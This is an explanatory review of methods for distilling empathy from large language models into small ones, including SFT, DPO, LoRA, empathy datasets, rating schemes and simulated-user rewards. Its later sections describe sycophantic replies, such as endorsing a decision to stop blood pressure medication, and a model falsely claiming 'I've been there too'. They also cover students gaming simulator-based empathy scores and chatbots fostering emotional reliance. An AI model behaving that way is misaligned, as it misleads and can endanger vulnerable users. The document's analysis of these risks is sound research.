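# Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models into Smaller Ones: Methods, Measurement and Side Effects

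## What it means to transfer empathy between models

Empathy distillation means training a small language model to answer distressed or confiding users with the kind of understanding found in a larger model's replies. The larger model (the teacher) supplies replies, probabilities or written reasoning, and the smaller one (the student) learns to reproduce them. "Empathy" here means a quality that readers perceive in a reply, whether or not the model feels anything.

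Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, give the example of someone who has been hearing strange noises around the house at night. A reply telling them to check that the doors are locked would be relevant and perhaps useful, but generic. The listener instead wrote "oh no! That's scary! What do you think it is?" To reply like that, a student model has to infer a fear that the message never names, acknowledge it in proportionate words, and ask a question before offering a remedy. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, warn that advice such as "You could go for a walk to relax" can offend or even harm if the supporter has not yet found out what is wrong.

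Psychologists divide empathy into dimensions, and *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses three. Cognitive empathy is understanding another person's thoughts, beliefs and intentions. Affective empathy is experiencing the other person's emotions, good or bad. Compassionate empathy adds being moved to help. In the conversation about the noises, "That's scary!" reads as affective, the question reads as cognitive because it tries to find out how the speaker sees the situation, and a later line, "I wish I could help you", is compassionate. A model can learn to write all of these lines, but affective empathy is defined as an experience, and researchers can train or score only its outward signs in the model's text.

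### What the student copies

Distillation is older than chatbots. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, used it to compress translation systems, and their definitions carry over to dialogue with little change. The simplest ingredient is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model that already writes fluent text trains further on example replies. For a conversation $x$ and an example reply $y$, the loss is

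$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's adjustable weights, $y_j$ for the $j$-th token of the reply (a word or piece of a word), and $y_{<j}$ for the tokens before it. At each position the student assigns a probability to the next token in the reply, and the loss is high where that probability is low. If the student gives "scary" a probability of 0.02, that token adds about 3.9 to the loss; at 0.5 it adds about 0.7. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the total loss over many conversations. The formula has no term for feelings. The student learns to write "scary" after a message about noises at night because the training examples contain that pattern, and it would learn a stock phrase just as readily.

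If the teacher wrote the example replies, SFT becomes sequence-level distillation, and the student learns to copy the teacher's text. Kim and Rush derived this method as an approximation. Ideally the student would match the teacher's probability for every possible sentence, but there are far too many to sum over, so they kept only the output of a search for the teacher's most probable sentence. The method worked well, even though in German-to-English translation the output of their narrowest search held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. A reply to a frightened person is presumably less constrained than a translation, so one example leaves out even more of what the teacher might have written.

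Token-level distillation recovers some of the missing information by copying the teacher's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j}\sum_{k \in V} q(k \mid x, y_{<j}) \log p_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<j})$$

The inner sum runs over every token $k$ in the vocabulary $V$, and $q$ is the teacher's probability for that token. Suppose the teacher puts 40% on "scary" and 30% on "frightening" after "That's". SFT on one reply teaches the student a single word, while the token-level loss teaches it that both are likely. Later work also uses other measures of the distance between the two distributions, known as divergences. The token-level loss needs the teacher's full probabilities, but companies that offer a model only through a paid interface return text without them, as *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Even with an open teacher, the standard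 methods assume that both models share a vocabulary, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out.

The student can also learn the teacher's reasoning. The teacher writes out intermediate steps before it answers (for example, this person is probably alone and afraid of an intruder, so ask before advising), and the student trains on both the steps and the reply. This needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a closed model. Training on the steps is meant to help the student respond to messages unlike any in the training set, where a memorised phrase would not fit.

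A student model can also learn from preferences between replies. It sees two answers to the same message and learns to favour one, most often through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on such pairs directly. Unlike a single example reply, a pair shows the student what to avoid as well as what to write. *SODA* (2026) describes an earlier method that paired teacher outputs with the student's own. In one of their set-ups, Xie and colleagues paired a large model's highly rated reply with a human reply that had scored lower.

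All of these methods have to change the student's weights, and changing billions of them takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way around the problem. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \tilde{\alpha}BA$$

$W_0$ is $m \times n$, $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $m or $n$, and $\tilde{\alpha}$ is a scaling factor. $B$ starts at zero, so the student is unchanged when training begins. Xie and colleagues used a rank of 8. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), LoRA often performs worse than full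 fine-tuning but tends to forget less of what the model learned earlier. That helps when a chatbot is meant to change its manner and keep its facts, though it doesn't guarantee that the facts will be kept.

### Why use a small model

Xie and colleagues are designing for phones and smart home devices, where people interact with software constantly and memory is scarce. *PRIDE* (2026) distils empathetic dialogue by a more elaborate method. Its teacher of 12 billion parameters used 23.4 GB of graphics memory, nearly all that a high-end consumer card has. A student of one billion used 2.8 GB and generated text about six times as fast. These measurements come from a desktop graphics card, so they don't show how the student would run on a phone. Developers who target phones usually compress the weights further. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of students with under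 a billion parameters, tested every model with its weights stored at 4 bits each.

Pushparaj (2024), in *Empowering Emotional Support Chatbots with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three small models, including Mistral 7B, for emotional support, citing cost and delay as the reasons. Privacy is another reason to use a small model. People tell these systems about break-ups, debts and diagnoses, and a model that runs on the phone can answer without sending the message to a company's server. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) describes a chatbot built to work without a connection. The privacy gain depends on the rest of the app, which could still upload its logs.

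A larger teacher model does not always produce a better student. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* cites controlled studies in which there was an optimal teacher size and too wide a gap between teacher and student made the student worse.

### A target without an answer key

A program can check a student model's answers in arithmetic but not in empathy, where quite different replies can be rated equally good. Xie and colleagues show five replies to a person whose takeaway bag split and dropped tacos on the ground. Human raters scored each reply from 1 (bad) to 3 (good). A human's reply, beginning "NOT THE TACOS!!!!", scored 1. Three models' replies scored 3: GPT-4 apologised and acknowledged the frustration, Gemini called the anger and embarrassment natural, and Mixtral offered help in getting another taco. SFT on any one of these three would penalise the student for writing either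 of the others.

Mixtral's reply also included the words "I've been there too", which is false because a language model has never dropped its lunch. The raters still gave the reply full marks. The falsehood is minor here, but it shows that raters can give high empathy scores to replies containing false statements. A student model that copies high-scoring replies will copy such statements along with the sympathy.

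People also don't agree closely on what counts as empathy. Hosseini and Caragea (2021), in *Distilling Knowledge for Empathy Detection*, attribute the small size of existing datasets to the subjectivity of empathy and the cost of labelling it. They also distinguish intended empathy, which the writer of a message reports, from perceived empathy, which a reader finds in it. Only perceived empathy is available for a chatbot, so the training target depends on who the readers are and what they are asked to rate.

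### History: from human conversations to synthetic ones, 2018–2023

Before researchers distilled empathy from large models, they collected examples of empathetic conversation from people. Rashkin and colleagues hired 810 US crowdworkers to build EmpatheticDialogues, a set of 24,850 short conversations. In each conversation, one worker described a situation tied to one of 32 emotion labels and then talked about it with another worker. The second worker couldn't see the label or description and responded only to what the first said in the conversation. Human evaluators found dialogue models that used this data more empathetic than models trained only on internet conversations.

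The conversations averaged just over four messages, enough to acknowledge a feeling but do little else. Liu and colleagues wanted supporters who would also explore a problem and help with it. Their dataset, ESConv, follows three stages (exploration, comforting, action) and labels each supporter message with one of eight strategies, such as asking a question or reflecting a feeling. Of 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed the training. The published set held 1,053 conversations averaging almost 30 messages, and the version in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) has 1,300. Help-seekers rated the intensity of their distress at an average of 4.04 out of 5 beforehand and 2.14 afterwards. Some of that fall comes from selection, because the approval rules favoured conversations in which the rating had dropped by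 at least a point.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a version of BlenderBot, an open chatbot, with about 90 million parameters on ESConv, and in 100 test conversations people preferred it to the original by 73 to 20. However, the model learned to talk like a peer. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) notes that ESConv's supporters were trained crowdworkers, and that peers often talk about themselves, which professional counselling discourages. Self-disclosure, such as "I feel the same way!", makes up 9.4% of the supporter messages. Such statements may be true of the person who wrote them, but not necessarily of a model that learns to imitate them.

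Hosseini and Caragea applied distillation to empathy in 2021, but to train a model that detects empathy in text, not one that writes empathetic messages. Their news dataset had only 1,860 labelled messages, so they added two tasks with more data, detecting emotion in tweets and sentiment in film reviews. They trained a separate teacher for each of the three tasks, then trained one student to imitate all three, gradually shifting its target from the teachers' predictions to the true labels. The average gain on the news data was about 4% in F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The teachers and student all started from the same pretrained model, BERT, so the method pooled knowledge across tasks without making the model smaller.

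ExTES is closer to current practice. In *Building Emotional Support Chatbots in the Era of LLMs*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2023) wrote and corrected 87 seed dialogues, many based on real ones, and had ChatGPT play both user and supporter in new dialogues modelled on them. They used the first thousand results as seeds for more. For about $210 in fees, they obtained 11,177 dialogues across 36 situations, fewer than 10% of which needed correction by hand. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on these dialogues using LoRA, which is effectively sequence-level distillation.

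Student volunteers who talked to both models preferred the one trained on ExTES to the one trained on ESConv by 51% to 21%, with the rest tied. ExTES is ten times larger, so the preference could come from ChatGPT's style, the amount of data, or both. Raters scored ChatGPT's dialogues slightly higher than the human-based seed dialogues on helpfulness, but slightly lower on how well the supporter understood the person (2.52 against 2.64 out of 3). Agreement between raters was only fair to moderate.

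### Warmth, sycophancy and emotional reliance

Warmth, sycophancy and emotional reliance may accompany the transferred empathy. Warmth is how much a text leads readers to infer friendly, well-meaning intent. Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when accuracy or good judgement calls for something else. Emotional reliance is depending on a chatbot for comfort or company so heavily that it harms the user or displaces other people. Warmth and sycophancy can appear in a single reply, but reliance develops over weeks or months of use, so rating individual replies will not detect it.

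Empathy and sycophancy can easily occur in the same reply. Suppose a man writes that he has stopped taking his blood pressure tablets because he feels fine, and that his wife's nagging hurts. A chatbot might answer that it must be painful not to be trusted, that he knows his own body best, and that it is there if he wants to talk. This reply takes his point of view, responds to the hurt and offers help, so it does well on all three dimensions of empathy, but it also endorses a dangerous decision. Another reply could be just as kind and add that high blood pressure often has no symptoms, so he should ring his doctor. A rater judging only empathy has no reason to mark the first reply down, and may prefer it because disagreement can read as cold. Cognitive empathy involves understanding why someone believes something, which doesn't require agreeing with them, and a single empathy score does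 not separate the two.

The early datasets contain little that would teach a student model the difference. The theory behind ESConv includes a skill called challenging, which means pointing out discrepancies or irrational beliefs. Liu and colleagues left it out because it usually takes professional experience, which was sensible given that they used crowdworkers. In ExTES, emotional validation and affirmation together account for 36.7% of the labelled strategies, nearly seven times the 5.5% for offering a different perspective and reframing negative thoughts. Validating a feeling is not sycophantic in itself, and these proportions describe the training text, not the behaviour of a model trained on it.

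## How empathy and warmth in text are measured

Researchers evaluate a distilled student by having people or a larger language model rate its replies, computing statistics from the text, or having the student talk to a simulated user that reports an emotional state. Some of these scores also serve as training labels that separate good replies from bad, or as a reward to maximise, so flaws in a measure can carry over to the student.

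### Human ratings

Xie and colleagues' training data includes ratings from *Are Large Language Models More Empathetic than Humans?* (Welivita and Pu, 2024). Welivita and Pu took 2,000 opening messages from EmpatheticDialogues, spread almost evenly over its 32 emotions, along with the reply a crowdworker had written to each. GPT-4, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct then answered the same messages. All four models date from 2023 and are several generations behind the teachers available in 2026.

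Welivita and Pu recruited 1,000 people through the crowdsourcing site Prolific to rate replies as Bad, Okay or Good, compared with how they would have answered themselves. Each person rated ten replies from a single source, without knowing what it was. The study kept sources separate because someone who has just read an excellent reply may rate the next one harshly. This design also lets later researchers add a new model with new raters, as long as raters' standards haven't changed.

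| Who wrote the reply | Good | Okay | Bad | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 986 | 672 | 342 | 28 |
| GPT-4 | 1,295 | 563 | 142 | 35 |
| LLaMA-2 | 1,219 | 607 | 174 | 53 |
| Mixtral | 1,192 | 603 | 205 | 61 |
| Gemini | 1,081 | 671 | 248 | 54 |

GPT-4's replies were rated Good 65% of the time and people's 49%, a relative difference of 31%. GPT-4 got about twice as many Good ratings as people when replying to apprehensive speakers, but the same number when replying to sad speakers. These results for single emotions are weak evidence, because each emotion has only about 60 messages and there are 128 such comparisons between a model and people. At the usual 5% threshold, about six of them would look significant even if there were no real differences.

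Replies may seem more caring just because they are longer, which could explain part of the gap between people and models. Length doesn't explain the ranking among the models, though, since GPT-4 ranked first and wrote the shortest replies of the four.

I'd worry more about the instructions, if the aim is to compare models with people.

The prompt that Welivita and Pu gave the models defined empathy in its cognitive, affective and compassionate forms, and the raters' tutorial used the same text. The crowdworkers who wrote the human replies in 2018 were chatting with a stranger and never saw that definition. This difference probably affected the ratings, because in an earlier test by the same researchers GPT-4 scored higher with this prompt than with a plain one. One message was about a grandmother who still sends food. The crowdworker answered, "My mom's always trying to send me food still.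 I'm a grown man". That reply would be unremarkable between friends, but it was rated Bad. GPT-4's reply, which remarked on how much the grandmother must care, was rated Good.

Raters also disagree. In a pilot with 100 people, Welivita and Pu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.28 on a three-point scale and 0.18 on a five-point scale, so they chose the three-point scale. In the main study, each reply received only one rating, so the individual labels are not very reliable. The overall ranking is fairly reliable because averaging over 2,000 ratings removes much of the noise.

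Xie and colleagues built their preference pairs from the individual labels. Different people had scored the two replies in each pair, so some pairs must contain replies that differ little but got different scores because one rater was stricter than the other.

The general finding holds under other designs. Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, showed each rater replies from several sources, which Welivita and Pu had avoided. In two studies, with 192 and 202 raters, people again judged the models' replies more empathic than those written by humans. Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) used a harder comparison, between ChatGPT and trained crisis responders. According to the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*, the chatbot produced empathetic replies more consistently than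 the responders did. The raters in that work were outsiders reading the exchange, so their scores don't show how a person in distress would have felt.

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, suggest that models do so well because they have learned a template that people like and use it consistently. They sort empathic language into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling or paraphrasing what the person wrote. Lee and colleagues had also found that models write in distinct, predictable styles. In distillation, a small student model can easily copy a template. A rater who sees ten replies may give the template full marks each time, but a user who gets it every evening could tire of it.

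Ratings also depend on whether readers know that a machine wrote the text. Welivita and Pu hid the source, but chatbot users normally know that they are talking to a machine. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* cites two studies whose titles give their main results, *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) and *People Choose to Receive Human Empathy Despite Rating AI Empathy Higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026). On that evidence, blind ratings probably overstate how much a student model would comfort its users, and a higher rating doesn't mean that people would choose the chatbot over a person.

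### Text statistics

Statistics take very little computation, so researchers can run them on thousands of replies. The oldest kind measures similarity to a reference reply, usually by counting shared words or phrases. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is the best-known example. The listener's reply to the noises at night was "oh no! That's scary! What do you think it is?" All six words of "What do you think is scary?" appear in that reference, but only two of the six in "How frightening. Is anyone with you?" do. A simple word count would score the first much higher, though the second is a better reply to a frightened person.

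Perplexity, which is closely related to the training loss, is the exponential of the average loss per token on a reference reply. A low value means the model gave the reference a high probability. *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Empathetic Response Generation* (2023) left it out because the models it compared had different vocabularies. Per-token averages aren't comparable between models that split the same sentence into different tokens.

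That study did report diversity, using a measure called Distinct-n:

$$\text{Distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

Distinct-1 is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "I'm so sorry, I'm so sorry" contains six words, three of them different, so it scores 0.5. A low score across many replies can indicate that the student model repeats a few stock phrases. A high score is less informative, since a list of random words would score close to 1.

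Other researchers check whether a reply expresses the right emotion. Welivita and Pu object that an empathetic reply need not be emotional, and "What do you think it is?" is a fair example. More elaborate classifiers look for several behaviours. EPITOME, for example, scores emotional reactions, interpretations of the person's experience, and attempts to explore it. In Welivita and Pu's pilot, EPITOME's emotional-reaction scores correlated at only 0.17 with people's ratings on the three-point scale. A student model could therefore score higher on such a classifier without readers noticing much difference.

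Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measure warmth in a less obvious way. Their score, SocioT Warmth, compares how likely a text is to come from someone close and well-meaning with how likely it is to come from someone distant or hostile. They put the text after four warm openings ("The friend said", and the same with lover, mentor and idol) and four cold ones (stranger, enemy, examiner and dictator). GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, then supplies the probability of each combination. For a text $s$ the score is

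$$T_{\text{warm}}(s) = \log \frac{P_{\text{warm}}(s)}{P_{\text{cold}}(s)}$$

where $P_{\text{warm}}$ is the sum of the probabilities for the warm openings, averaged over 100 runs, and $P_{\text{cold}}$ is the same for the cold ones.

Suppose the reply is "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful." In this invented example, the four warm versions have probabilities of 3, 1, 1 and 1 trillionths, totaling 6, and the cold versions have 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 trillionths, totaling 2. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm, 1.10, is the score. Equal totals would give a score of 0, and a colder text would score below 0. Differences between real sets of replies can be far smaller. Cheng and colleagues also have a score for human-like tone. In one large dataset, the replies that users preferred differed by 0.04 on this score, or about 4%, from those they rejected.

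To check the warmth score, four students who already knew the project labelled 60 model outputs and 60 web texts as warm or cold. They agreed moderately well, and the texts that most of them called warm had higher scores on average. This is reasonable support for using the score on large groups of texts, but weaker support for using it to rank two similar replies.

The score also depends partly on subject matter. "How do I talk to a friend about their boyfriend?" scores as warm and "This election used FPTP" as cold, though neither shows much feeling towards the reader. GPT-2 was trained mostly on American English, so the score reflects American ideas of how friends and strangers talk. It also covers only the first 300 characters, about 50 or 60 words. If a chatbot opens with sympathy and corrects a dangerous mistake in its second paragraph, the score may reflect only the sympathy.

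People do not always prefer warmer text. Across five datasets of user preferences, Cheng and colleagues found that the preferred replies were slightly less warm. Some participants in their study disliked a machine claiming to be sorry. However, the datasets mostly cover general requests, and Cheng and colleagues cite work in which people favour more empathetic language when they want emotional support.

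### Model judges

A win rate is how often a judge, shown a message and two replies, picks the student model's reply as the more empathetic one. A student can have a high win rate against a poor opponent and still write poor replies. Most researchers now use a large language model as the judge because it is fast and cheap, but that justifies the choice only if its verdicts resemble those of competent people.

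*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares how three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three models rated 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. All of them answered the same 21 questions, drawn from four existing or new rating schemes. The models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) performed similarly, so the detailed comparison uses only Gemini.

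The measure of agreement was a weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of conversations to which one rater gives score $i$ and the other gives $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two rated independently but each still gave every score as often overall. Because the formula squares the gap between scores, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

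| Question | Expert and expert | Experts and model | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 21 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Empathy, as a single question | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The model's median agreement with the experts was about the same as the experts' median agreement with each other. This comparison slightly favors the model, because Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with another single expert but compared the model with the median of all three, which is less noisy than one expert's rating. Even so, the model was clearly closer to the experts than the crowdworkers were.

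The model did best on features that are explicit in the wording, such as questions and advice, and did badly at spotting replies that dismiss someone's feelings. In one conversation the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts counted as dismissive because it treats a personal problem as one everybody has. One crowdworker counted it as validation. A judge model that misses dismissals could pass a student model that dismisses people's feelings in kind language.

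The low figure of 0.35 for the single empathy question also matters for win rates, which usually rest on one similarly broad question. It doesn't apply directly, because choosing between two replies is a different task from rating one and may be easier. Kumar and colleagues also gave their models worked examples in the prompt, so the reliability they found can't be assumed to hold for a prompt that only asks which reply is more empathetic. Xie and colleagues judged their student models with both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which at least shows where the judges differ.

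Splitting empathy into more questions helps only if the answers can differ. In one of the schemes, experts rated separately whether the person would feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. Their answers overlapped so heavily that eight of the scheme's nine scores were largely redundant. A student model that improves on all of these scores may therefore have improved in only one respect.

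Some papers report F1 instead of kappa for their judges, but F1 can be badly misleading on a rating scale. Researchers often compute it by splitting the scale in two, and the result depends on where they split it. In one comparison of an expert's ratings with the crowd's, on whether the person would feel accepted, F1 for the same ratings ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on the split.

It is also unclear whose ratings a judge should match. For one dataset, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had asked for support. Crowdworkers agreed with those people better than experts did on six of the nine questions, with median agreement of 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. They suspect that the crowdworkers and the people seeking support were both being polite, since crowdworkers gave higher scores than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. That may be so, but a comforting reply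 is supposed to change the recipient's reaction, and an agreement of 0.11 means that expert ratings are a poor guide to it. A model that has learned to match the experts may be a poor guide too.

### Simulated users

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tried to capture how a user reacts during a conversation, which a judge reading a finished reply can't observe. Its "sentient" agent is a language model prompted to play the user and write down a number for the user's mood.

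Each simulated user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting to vent without hearing advice. Rules also describe how the character would react to different kinds of reply. After every message from the chatbot, the simulator reasons about how the character would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the character's next message. The final score is the chatbot's result. The benchmark has 100 scenarios, and the default simulator is DeepSeek-V3, an open model.

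The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored highest, at 79.9, while the August 2024 version scored 31.8. The scores don't show whether the newer version understood people better or had become better at pleasing them.

Zhang and colleagues report that the emotion score has a correlation of 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess counselling relationships. The questionnaire ratings came from DeepSeek-V3 rather than from clients. The model wrote the simulated user's inner thoughts and then rated how well they fitted the questionnaire's statements. DeepSeek-V3 also supplied the ratings of dialogue quality, which have a correlation of 0.79 with the emotion score. These correlations show that the model is consistent with itself, but they don't establish that the emotion score is psychologically valid.

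Two other checks are more useful. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the simulator with GPT-4o or one of two versions of Gemini 2.5, the ranking of ten chatbots changed little (rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94). They also showed four people 100 points in conversations and asked whether the user's mood should go up or down. The people agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time and with each other 78.5%. That is encouraging, but it is easy to agree on up or down. If the simulator and a person each answered "up" at random 80% of the time, they would still agree on 68% of cases. The four people, like the simulator, were also guessing at someone else's feelings.

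The same team at Tencent then turned the test into a training method. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The model talks to a simulated user for up to ten turns and receives a reward equal to the final emotion score divided by 100. Training then makes the kinds of reply that earned high rewards more likely. A larger model still shapes the small one by estimating how each reply would make someone feel, but this isn't distillation in the usual sense because the small model doesn't learn by copying text.

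Wang and colleagues tried two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, each with and without having the model write out its reasoning before it replies. They tested the resulting models on emotional support and casual chat.

| Model | Emotional support | Casual chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| PPO, no written reasoning | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PPO, with written reasoning | 79.2 | 62.1 |
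| GRPO, no written reasoning | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO, with written reasoning | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.7 | 83.0 |

The best version's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, level with GPT-4o, and the model largely kept its ability in mathematics and coding. The share of its support conversations that ended with the simulated user's score below 10 fell from 76% before training to 9% after.

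A score of 79.2 may not mean the same thing after a model has been trained to raise it. A measure can track a quality well until it becomes a training target, because training also rewards anything else that raises the score. Wang and colleagues argue that their reward resists this because it is "verifiable" and deterministic, and because the simulated users vary in what they want. The variety should help, since a student model can't please every simulated user with the same trick. But "verifiable" is too strong a term, because determinism makes the simulator's ratings repeatable without showing that they are correct.

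Their own results give some reason for doubt. They observe that models trained without written reasoning tend to settle on safe, generic lines such as "I'm here for you", yet those models scored 61.7 and 68.3, similar to or higher than o3. Either the generic lines were less common than the description suggests, or the simulator gives them high scores. The casual-chat results also raise doubts. The best trained model matches GPT-4o on the kind of conversation it trained on but scores almost 19 points lower than GPT-4o on casual chat. Some of the improvement does carry over, since the model gained 24 points on casual chat, but that test uses the same simulation framework.

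DeepSeek-V3 was the default simulator in both training and testing, so the reported gain includes anything the student learned about DeepSeek-V3 in particular. The high agreement between simulators in the earlier study doesn't rule out such an effect, because none of the chatbots compared there had trained against any of those simulators. Ratings from real users who talked to the model before and after training would be much better evidence of empathy than the score of 79.2.

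### Accuracy and later effects

None of these measures checks whether a reply is true. The chatbot that endorsed a man's decision to stop his blood pressure tablets could score well on all of them. GPT-2's probabilities describe how likely a sentence is to follow "The friend said", and bad medical advice can be a likely continuation. Kumar and colleagues' 21 questions cover how much practical advice a supporter gave, but not whether it was right. Under one of their schemes, supporters should avoid unsolicited advice, so the better reply could lose marks for telling the man to ring his doctor. If the simulated user's hidden intention is to hear that he was right, agreeing with him is the obvious way to raise his score.

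The measures also cover too little time to detect emotional reliance. Even whole conversations are short, with a median length of between 2 and 13 turns in Kumar and colleagues' four datasets and a maximum of ten in RLVER's training. RLVER also prompts the model to improve the user's mood or make the relationship closer. If a lonely person came back every night and stopped ringing friends, the final emotion score of each conversation could still be high. To detect that, researchers would have to follow the same people for weeks and ask how they are, how much they use the chatbot and who else they talk to.

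## Two-step fine-tuning: GPT-4o teaches two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters

Xie and colleagues presented their experiment in August 2025 at SIGDIAL, a conference on dialogue research. Their main teacher was GPT-4o, and their students were LLaMA-3.1-8B, from Meta, and Mistral-7B-v0.3, from the French company Mistral. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged which of two replies was more empathetic. Before fine-tuning, it chose GPT-4o's reply over LLaMA's 96.8% of the time and over Mistral's 98.4% of the time. After fine-tuning, it chose the best students' replies more often than GPT-4o's.

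The evidence that the student models became more empathetic consists of choices made by two other language models, which often disagreed with each other. No people rated the students' replies.

### Highly rated replies, then pairs

Training has two steps: SFT on replies that scored well, then DPO on pairs in which one reply scored better than the other. The scores are the human ratings, from 1 to 3, in Welivita and Pu's dataset of 2,000 messages.

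For each of the four models in the dataset, Xie and colleagues sorted the messages by the scores of the human reply and the model's reply. If both replies scored 3, both became SFT examples. If the human reply scored 1 or 2 and the model's scored 3, the two became a DPO pair with the model's reply preferred. The researchers used all other messages for testing.

Under this rule, every message on which the model's reply scored 3 goes into training. With GPT-4, that leaves 705 test messages, all with replies that scored below 3. Some of them are probably harder to answer well, but that shouldn't favour a tuned student over its untuned version, because both answer the same messages.

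For the message about the dropped tacos, for example, the human reply ("NOT THE TACOS!!!!") scored 1 and the replies from GPT-4, Gemini and Mixtral each scored 3, so the message produces a DPO pair for each of those models. LLaMA-2's reply scored only 2, so the LLaMA-2 dataset uses the same message for testing. Xie and colleagues also trained a student on all four datasets combined, but they don't explain how they kept such messages from appearing in both the training and test data.

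DPO uses both replies in a pair. For a message $x$ with preferred reply $y^+$ and rejected reply $y^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the student's probability for a whole reply, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is that probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the student from just before this step. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin, in square brackets, measures how far the student has moved towards the preferred reply and away from the rejected one.

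At the start, the student and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that after some training the student is about 55 times as likely as before to produce GPT-4's taco reply (a log-ratio of 4) and about 1/400 as likely to produce the human reply (a log-ratio of −6). The margin is then $4 - (-6) = 10$. Xie and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, so $\sigma(0.1 \times 10) = 0.731$ and the loss falls to 0.313.

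Those factors of 55 and 400 apply to whole replies, so the change per token is much smaller. GPT-4's replies average 35 tokens and the human ones 28, so a margin of 10 requires each token's probability to change by only about a sixth. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so the margin could still be 10 if GPT-4's reply became slightly less likely and the human reply very much less likely. A student can therefore lower its loss mostly by learning which replies to avoid.

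The formula comes from an older procedure, in which developers first trained a separate model to predict a reward $r(x,y)$ for each reply and then trained the language model to earn high rewards without drifting far from the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the best possible solution to that problem has a known form:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

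$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log (p^*/p_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for every reply to a given message, it cancels when we subtract one reply's reward from another's, leaving $\beta$ times the margin. The student's probabilities therefore replace the reward model. A smaller $\beta$ lets the student drift further from the reference for the same difference in reward.

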